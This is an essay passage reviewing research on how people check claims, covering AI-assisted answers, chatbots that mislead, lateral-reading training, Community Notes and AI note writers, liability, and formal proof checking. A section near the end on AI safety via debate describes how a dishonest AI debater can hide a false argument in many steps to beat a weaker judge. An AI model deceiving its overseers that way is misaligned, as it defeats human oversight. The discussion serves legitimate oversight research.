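Across the unpaid conditions of the last three experiments, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, access to AI also raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payments and from 38 to 74 with them.

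Payments made people ask the AI less often and raised their accuracy when it was available, but only to between 14% and 17%. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The paid participants with AI got most answers wrong, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI. They would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. But the sums were small, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

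This design measures how people rely on wrong advice, not how much AI usually helps or harms them. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked questions the model would get wrong. When they tried the same questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. People used to getting good answers from AI had some reason to expect one here. The researchers also did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere.

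In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they asked 1,372 people to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

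In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

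People became more selective when Shaw and Nave paid them 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They then rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Because people got the money and the feedback together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. People may also find it easier to catch an error in a puzzle than in a film question, because a puzzle contains all the evidence needed to check the answer, whereas someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform in a film cannot work it out.

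### Why do unchecked answers seem trustworthy?

When people talk to each other, a quick, clear and specific answer is a reasonable sign that the speaker knows the answer, because someone who doesn't is more likely to hesitate or be vague. But a language model can produce a wrong answer as quickly and fluently as a right one, so speed and fluency don't help people tell them apart.

Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender most readily when answers are fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative, but their experiments do not test this directly because they did not vary how the chatbot wrote or how quickly it replied. People given only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, slightly less than the 54% for people without a limit, so time pressure does not seem to have driven people to the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cannot tell whether their participants stopped answering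 "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because a ready answer was easier to commit to, or because the AI's fluency kept them from noticing their own uncertainty.

The evidence about conversational style is better. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This was true even of absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Sundar suggests that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question. A doctor who responds closely to what a patient says has probably listened, which is a reason to trust the doctor's advice, but an assistant can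 respond just as closely while making a false claim.

Liao and Sundar also gave each person one of four versions of the assistant. One had no way to check the answer, one showed a small warning icon, one had an optional button for checking and one required people to press the button before continuing. Nearly half of the people with a choice checked the answer, far more than the 1% of visits on which Pew saw anyone open a cited source. But the people in this study had agreed to test the assistant, and the button found the evidence for them. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, not among those who saw the warning icon, though people who chose to press the button may already have been more doubtful.

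A citation can reassure people even if they never open it. This is reasonable for a book or an academic paper, where a reader can partly rely on other readers' checks and on the author's fear of being embarrassed by them. There is much less reason to trust an unopened citation in an AI summary. The model has no reputation to protect, although its developer does. Google may also word the summary differently for the next person, so a mistake that one reader finds may not be corrected for others. And if almost nobody opens the links, a citation that doesn't support its claim will usually go unnoticed.

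The citation may also make people feel that they could check the answer if they needed to, which could lead them to treat it as if someone had already checked it. None of these studies tests that explanation. However, Blanchard and colleagues report that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, which they attribute to sources making answers easier to check, though participants in an experiment may open sources more often than people searching at home. Explanations, by contrast, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

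### When is it reasonable not to check?

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice usually makes sense. Under the cost-benefit rule for checking, an answer about how long to boil an egg is rarely worth checking against a second source. More importantly, a check helps only if it is reliable enough. A user who always trusts their own quick search over a more reliable assistant when the two disagree would do better not to check, just as Huemer's layperson would do better not to overrule the experts.

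Even Shaw and Nave's unreliable chatbot may have helped people overall. The average of their scores with right and wrong advice is about 51%, compared with 46% when they worked alone. On these figures, a chatbot would improve accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people treated a better or worse chatbot the same way. A chatbot can also help more when people are in a hurry. Under the 30-second limit, people who regularly used the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, while people solved 33% of the puzzles for which they had no chatbot.

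The comparison also depends on what people would use instead. Aslett and colleagues found that searching online about false news articles can mislead people too. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the sites that summaries cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results (0.73 versus 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). For health questions, however, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages summaries cited did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of quality. Summaries also drew more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sources.

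An assistant's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be almost perfect on capital cities and almost always wrong about film costumes. Users who know this can rely on it for capital cities but not for costumes, but they can't learn it from the answers themselves, which are fluent on both topics. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings about mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors.

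An accurate assistant also doesn't guarantee that its users will be accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople used leading AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and where to seek care. The models did better alone than the people who consulted them, and those people did no better than others who used their usual resources. One possible reason is that users left out symptoms the model needed. Checking the model's answer against a medical website might not have revealed the problem, because the answer could have been right for the symptoms they had described.

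Courts and tribunals have had to decide who should have checked an AI system's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. But courts in several countries penalised lawyers for submitting filings that cited cases an AI system had invented. Both outcomes put the duty on whoever could check most easily, since an airline knows its own policies and a lawyer can look up a case in minutes.

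## What makes checking cheaper or heuristics more reliable?

An airline can look up its own policies in minutes, but most people who come across a doubtful claim cannot check it so easily. Training can teach them quicker checks, an institution can check once on behalf of a large audience, and a law or contract can hold speakers liable for their errors. AI systems can also do some of the checking. These remedies reduce different parts of the burden of checking, and some have done much better in trials than others.

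### Leaving the page

In *Reading Less and Learning More*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative group.

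| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for assessing the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |

The fact-checkers used *lateral reading*, which means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He learned from Wikipedia that the College's founders had broken away from the Academy over adoption by gay couples. When he went back to the article, he saw that its advice against singling out any group of pupils was probably aimed at programmes to protect gay pupils.

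Most of the historians studied the site without leaving it. Seven of the ten commented on the article's references, and one trusted it a little more because it cited the journal *Pediatrics*, which the rival Academy publishes. Among the students, 60% judged the College's site more reliable, some because of its layout or lack of advertisements.

Lateral reading works because the owner of a website controls its logo, layout and references but has much less control over what newspapers and encyclopaedias write about it. It also takes little training, since a reader can find out who runs the College without knowing any research on bullying. But it checks the source rather than the claim. It also still depends on testimony, so a reader who distrusts Wikipedia and the newspapers it cites will gain little from it.

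The fact-checkers also read through search results before choosing one, a habit that Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017) calls "click restraint". Historians and students often clicked on the top result, which may partly explain why ordinary searching can backfire. But the groups were small, and the fact-checkers may have known more about American lobby groups, so the comparison does not show that anyone can learn to do what they did.

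### How well does the training work?

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 American high-school students, whose teachers gave them six lessons based on the fact-checkers' methods, with 228 students in ordinary classes. The students who took the lessons improved significantly and, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, were twice as likely to spot questionable websites as before.

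*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of training in how to judge sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations across all methods and 0.55 for lateral reading. An effect of 0.55 means the average trained person would do better than about 71% of untrained people. But results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 1.44. Across all methods, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgements of credibility (0.29), so some people evidently learned the steps without getting much better at telling good sources from bad.

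Larger and longer trials have been less encouraging. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) randomly assigned 2,666 German adults to learn lateral reading, to learn how to search for evidence on a specific claim, or to a control group. Both kinds of training slightly improved people's ability to tell trustworthy news from untrustworthy news, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved and the researchers no longer found a difference between them. Lateral reading seemed to help by lowering trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim seemed to raise trust in trustworthy ones.

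*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg, 2025) found no significant benefit for students in Sweden three months after a fact-checking workshop of about half an hour. The students also did not report using verification tools more often. The researchers had planned for 1,000 students but could match the results of only 459, so they might have missed a small effect.

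Half an hour is very little practice, and the effects of more practice may last longer. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites studies in which people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments from school lessons or a podcast still benefited a year later. On this evidence, a short course in lateral reading takes little time and probably helps for a while, but few people keep up the habit without reminders.

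### Choosing what to ignore

Even with a quick method that takes four minutes per claim, someone who reads 100 claims a day would need nearly seven hours to check them all. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg and two colleagues therefore argue that people need *critical ignoring*, the ability to choose what to ignore and where to direct their limited attention. They recommend that people remove distractions from their devices, use lateral reading to decide quickly whether a source deserves any attention, and refuse to respond to trolls. Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) say critical ignoring adds to critical thinking rather than replacing it.

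The cost-benefit rule supports much of this advice, because a reader would usually act the same way whether or not an outrageous post about strangers was true. Ignoring a post also avoids the repetition that makes false claims feel true.

Critical ignoring is difficult because people have to decide what to ignore before they know whether it is true. Someone who ignores every source her community distrusts will save a lot of time, but if the community is wrong, she will never find out. Lateral reading reduces this risk only if she is willing to consult people outside the community. The case for critical ignoring rests mostly on reasoning and on trials of its separate parts. The trials of lateral reading do not measure whether people end up ignoring the right things.

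### One check for many readers

A newspaper can spend a week checking a story because a million people will read it. Szegőfi and Heintz, in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, give the example of a businessman suspected of murder. A reporter talks to the police and looks for other witnesses and camera footage, an editor looks for inconsistencies and weighs the evidence, and an editor-in-chief decides whether to publish. Readers, who have not met the witnesses, only have to judge whether the newspaper is reliable, which takes much less work than judging every source behind every story.

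Szegőfi and Heintz argue that such institutions grew out of an earlier information overload. Between 1836 and 1854, as taxes on newspapers fell, circulation in England rose from 39 million copies to 122 million. With so much to read, people had a reason to pay someone to sort it, and some papers invested in a reputation for accuracy. But a paper can also succeed by entertaining or flattering its readers, so people who want news do not necessarily want it checked.

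Journalists who cover research often lack the competence to assess what their expert sources tell them, as the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) admits in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*. He describes how quotation can replace verification, since a reporter who quotes a professor's claim only has to show that the professor said it. A reader who trusts a newspaper to have checked the claim may therefore be relying on a reporter who had no better evidence for choosing between experts than any other layperson.

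### Community Notes

Social media companies have tried sharing the work of checking claims among their users. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers called contributors can propose a short note that adds context to a misleading post, and other contributors rate whether the note is helpful. Readers then see the note directly under the post, with almost no effort on their part. Meta has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar system.

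X does not simply count votes. Its algorithm, in its basic form, predicts how contributor *u* will rate note *n* as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the contributor is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note's slant fits the contributor's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for these factors, and X displays the note if iₙ is high enough. Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left. A note that 90% of them and 10% of the others find helpful gets 74 votes, while one that 70% of each side find helpful gets 70. The first note would rank higher in a simple count, but the second ranks higher under X's method. Agreement between people who usually disagree gives readers a better cue than the number of likes, because such people are less likely to be copying one another or defending the same side.

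The Community Notes that appear on X seem to be good. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, cite outside research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One study found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But Fortune (2025) reports that more than 90% of notes stayed unpublished, according to an analysis of all 1.76 million in the data X had released by March 2025. Published notes are also often late. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an average wait of 26 hours, and evidence that a note attached after 47 hours does little to slow a post's spread.

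Wack and colleagues also examined which claims get notes, using 2,250 posts about vaccines for which somebody had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 Americans how believable each post was and how hard it would be to check. Posts that were easy to check received a visible note 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for posts that were both hard to check and believable.

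Contributors proposed just as many notes for hard posts as for easier ones, but fewer people rated those notes. Each extra point on the five-point difficulty scale went with about six fewer ratings for the leading note, and most of the drop was in favourable ratings. Raters mostly skipped the notes rather than objecting to them, as one would expect of people who get nothing for their effort and can leave the work to somebody else.

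Wack and colleagues used an AI fact-checker and found no sign that the harder claims were more often true, which would have justified raters in holding back. Notes on harder posts contained slightly fewer links, so some may have deserved less support. Only two people judged each post, and they often disagreed, which probably makes the measured effect of difficulty too small. The study covers only vaccines, and it cannot prove that effort discouraged raters.

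The missing notes can mislead readers who assume that a post without a note has passed a check. Suppose half of the believable, hard-to-check posts in such a sample are true, and true posts never get a note. If 4.6% of the false posts get one, the absence of a note raises the chance that a post is true only from 50% to 51%.

### Making the speaker pay for error

A listener may not need to check a claim if the speaker loses enough by being wrong. Suppose one dealer's bicycles have a 5% chance of developing a serious fault within a year and another's have a 50% chance. A guarantee that pays £200 for such a fault costs the first dealer £10 per bicycle on average and the second £100. If buyers will pay £40 extra for a guaranteed bicycle, only the first dealer gains by offering the guarantee, so buyers can tell from the offer which bicycles are better. Unlike the penalty in the inspection game,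 the guarantee still works when buyers stop inspecting, because a serious fault becomes obvious in use.

A guarantee gives buyers little protection if they can't prove the fault. A garage can safely promise to refund any customer who proves that a repair was unnecessary, because hardly any customer can prove it. A guarantee is also worthless if the seller has disappeared or has no money by the time the fault appears.

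Reputation works in much the same way, with lost business as the penalty. If a newspaper would gain £10,000 from a false story and lose £200,000 in future sales if readers found out, lying is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Szegőfi and Heintz point out that in small societies, where people dealt face to face, anyone who spread falsehoods risked losing influence. Someone posting anonymously has almost no reputation to lose. For credence goods, the chance of discovery may be close to zero even if the seller is well known.

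Larger penalties for false claims also discourage people from saying things that are true but hard to prove. Suppose an editor is 90% sure that a minister took a bribe, expects the story to earn £50,000, and would owe £1 million in damages if it were wrong. The expected damages are £100,000, twice what the story would earn, so she drops it. If the story is true, the public loses that information. Liability therefore works better for claims about a speaker's own product, which the speaker can usually check more easily than anyone else, than for investigations of people who want to hide something.

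### When do rivals reveal the truth?

Courts rely on opponents to expose each other's omissions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this works. In their model, parties with a stake in a decision give evidence to a judge. They can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

A sophisticated judge may need to hear from only one party. If a seller refuses to reveal a battery's test score, the judge can assume the worst. A seller whose battery scored 9 out of 10 will then reveal the score to avoid looking worse, and so will one whose battery scored 8, and so on down. But this works only if the judge knows what the seller could have revealed and what the seller wants. An unsophisticated judge takes the evidence at face value and overlooks what is missing.

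Competition can protect such a judge if the parties' interests are opposed enough. For every wrong decision the judge might make, some party must prefer the right one and be able to produce the evidence for it. Suppose a factory has done £4 million worth of damage to a village's water. If the judge is about to award £6 million, the factory will produce evidence that this is too much, and if the judge is about to award £2 million, the villagers will produce evidence that it is too little. The judge therefore reaches the right figure without needing to know anything about water.

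The result doesn't hold if both sides prefer the same mistake. Two makers of painkillers may expose each other's exaggerations, but neither gains by telling customers that a mild headache will probably go away without treatment. The result also fails if the villagers can't afford to test the water, because they then have no evidence to correct the judge with.

The hardest condition to meet is that nobody can fake evidence. In Scott's debates, creationists and biologists had opposed interests, but the audience could not tell sound claims about fossils from unsound ones. Courts try to meet the condition by punishing perjury and letting each side examine documents, which makes evidence more reliable before the judge weighs it.

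### AI systems as checkers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. By June 2026, one such system, run by X's own team, was writing 52% of the notes that readers saw, according to Miller and colleagues. An independent count by the news outlet Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. People's ratings still determine which notes appear.

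Raters seem to like AI-written Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18% of them became visible between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes, though AI and human writers may have chosen different posts. To address this, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. A smaller share of the AI's notes became visible (13% compared with 18%), apparently because they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. But individual ratings favoured the AI, by about 10 percentage points among politically moderate raters and by less among those at either extreme. Its lead was larger on health, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content such as images.

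These results measure approval, and people in the persuasion experiments were about as likely to approve of false claims as true ones. Raters on X may be better judges because they have time to open a note's links, but the ratings cannot show how many open them.

More AI-written notes may also do little for plausible falsehoods. In Wack and colleagues' data, which end before AI writers joined, people had already written enough notes on the hard posts, but there were too few raters. AI writers also have an incentive to avoid such posts, because X sets each writer's daily note limit partly by how often raters approve its notes. The X team's own system skips posts it predicts are unlikely to earn a visible note.

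AI can make checking much faster. The AI fact-checker that Wack and colleagues used took an average of 77 seconds per post for the hardest third of posts and 66 for the easiest third, far less than professionals need. But readers who rely on it have to know how often it is wrong. Testing that requires claims already established as true or false, and the claims people most need help with are often still unresolved.

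Using a second AI system to check the first helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 2% of the answers will still be wrong after the check. If the two systems learned the same falsehoods and the checker can recognize only half of the errors, 6% will still be wrong, so a user who expects 2% will be far too confident.

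Relying on a good assistant to check claims may also make people worse at judging evidence themselves. In Trattner's theory, people learn to judge evidence mainly by examining it, and they examine it less as an assistant proves reliable. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives this as much weight as if she had checked 20 of its answers herself. After 30 correct answers in a row, she will estimate its reliability at 96% ((20 × 0.9 + 30) ÷ 50) and check less often. The theory predicts that people who believe their assistant sometimes makes mistakes will be better judges of evidence months later than people who believe it never does. Trattner has tested this only in simulations. If the theory is right, designers could protect people's skills by asking them questions that the assistant's verdict does not answer, such as which change to a study would alter the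 conclusion.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Some AI researchers hope that debates between AI systems can help people judge answers they could not check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two systems argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides who wins. The judge would only have to settle the narrow point on which the debaters finally disagree, rather than follow the whole case. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

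Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges picked the right one of two answers 60% of the time and weaker AI judges 48%. After a debate, these figures rose to 88% and 76%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas the AI persuaders in the experiments on politics became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

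The setting came close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. The debaters had directly opposed aims and could both read the story, and software marked which quotations from it were genuine. Results are weaker when those conditions are less fully met. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything the debaters did, the results were mixed.

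Debate can also fail if both systems have learned the same falsehood, because neither will challenge it. Beth Barnes and Christiano described another problem, obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many steps that its honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. The judge then sees a detailed case and an opponent who can only insist that it must be wrong.

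### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, a panel of 12 referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in formal languages so that a computer could check every step. The project finished in 2014.

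Much of that work used a program called HOL Light. Its *kernel*, the part that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, is only a few hundred lines long. Other software, or an AI system, can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel will reject any wrong step. Experts therefore have to examine the kernel carefully only once, and checking each new proof after that takes mostly computing time.

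The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, another widely used system, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A statement can also be true only because it covers no cases. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. A person who knows the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that may be one page instead of several hundred.

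The same limit applies to software. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification covers everything users need.

Most claims about the world have no such certificate, because they rest on data that a computer cannot prove genuine, such as the ice measurements. A digital signature can help by showing that a file came from someone who held a particular organisation's key and that nobody has altered it since. This rules out some forgeries, but the instruments may still have been faulty, or the organisation may have signed invented data.

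### Will checking become the scarce resource?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will increasingly limit what the economy gains. They rely on a theoretical model rather than measurements. The model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing and accumulated knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. These two costs divide tasks into four groups.

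| | People can afford to verify the result | People cannot afford to verify the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Firms can automate safely | Firms are tempted to use unverified work, and hidden errors build up |
| Hard to automate | People do the work, and others can judge it | People do the work, and others cannot readily judge it |

In the model, the top right group grows because the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification. A firm gains by using unverified work in this group as long as other people bear most of the harm, much like the Facebook users who shared articles without reading them. There may also be fewer human checkers, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the profit to go to whoever can verify results or insure customers against errors, and recommend that governments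 treat the means of verification as a public good.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that verification will remain limited by human time. Machine-checked proofs are an exception, and AI systems have already cut the work of some systematic reviews from years to days. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. How much those blind spots overlap has to be measured, which their model does not do, and the overlap probably differs from field to field.

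Community Notes is a small example of the shortage they predict. Since AI writers joined, they have helped raise the number of notes that become visible each day by 86%, but a note needs about ten ratings from people before it has a realistic chance of appearing. Among the notes still undecided in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings.
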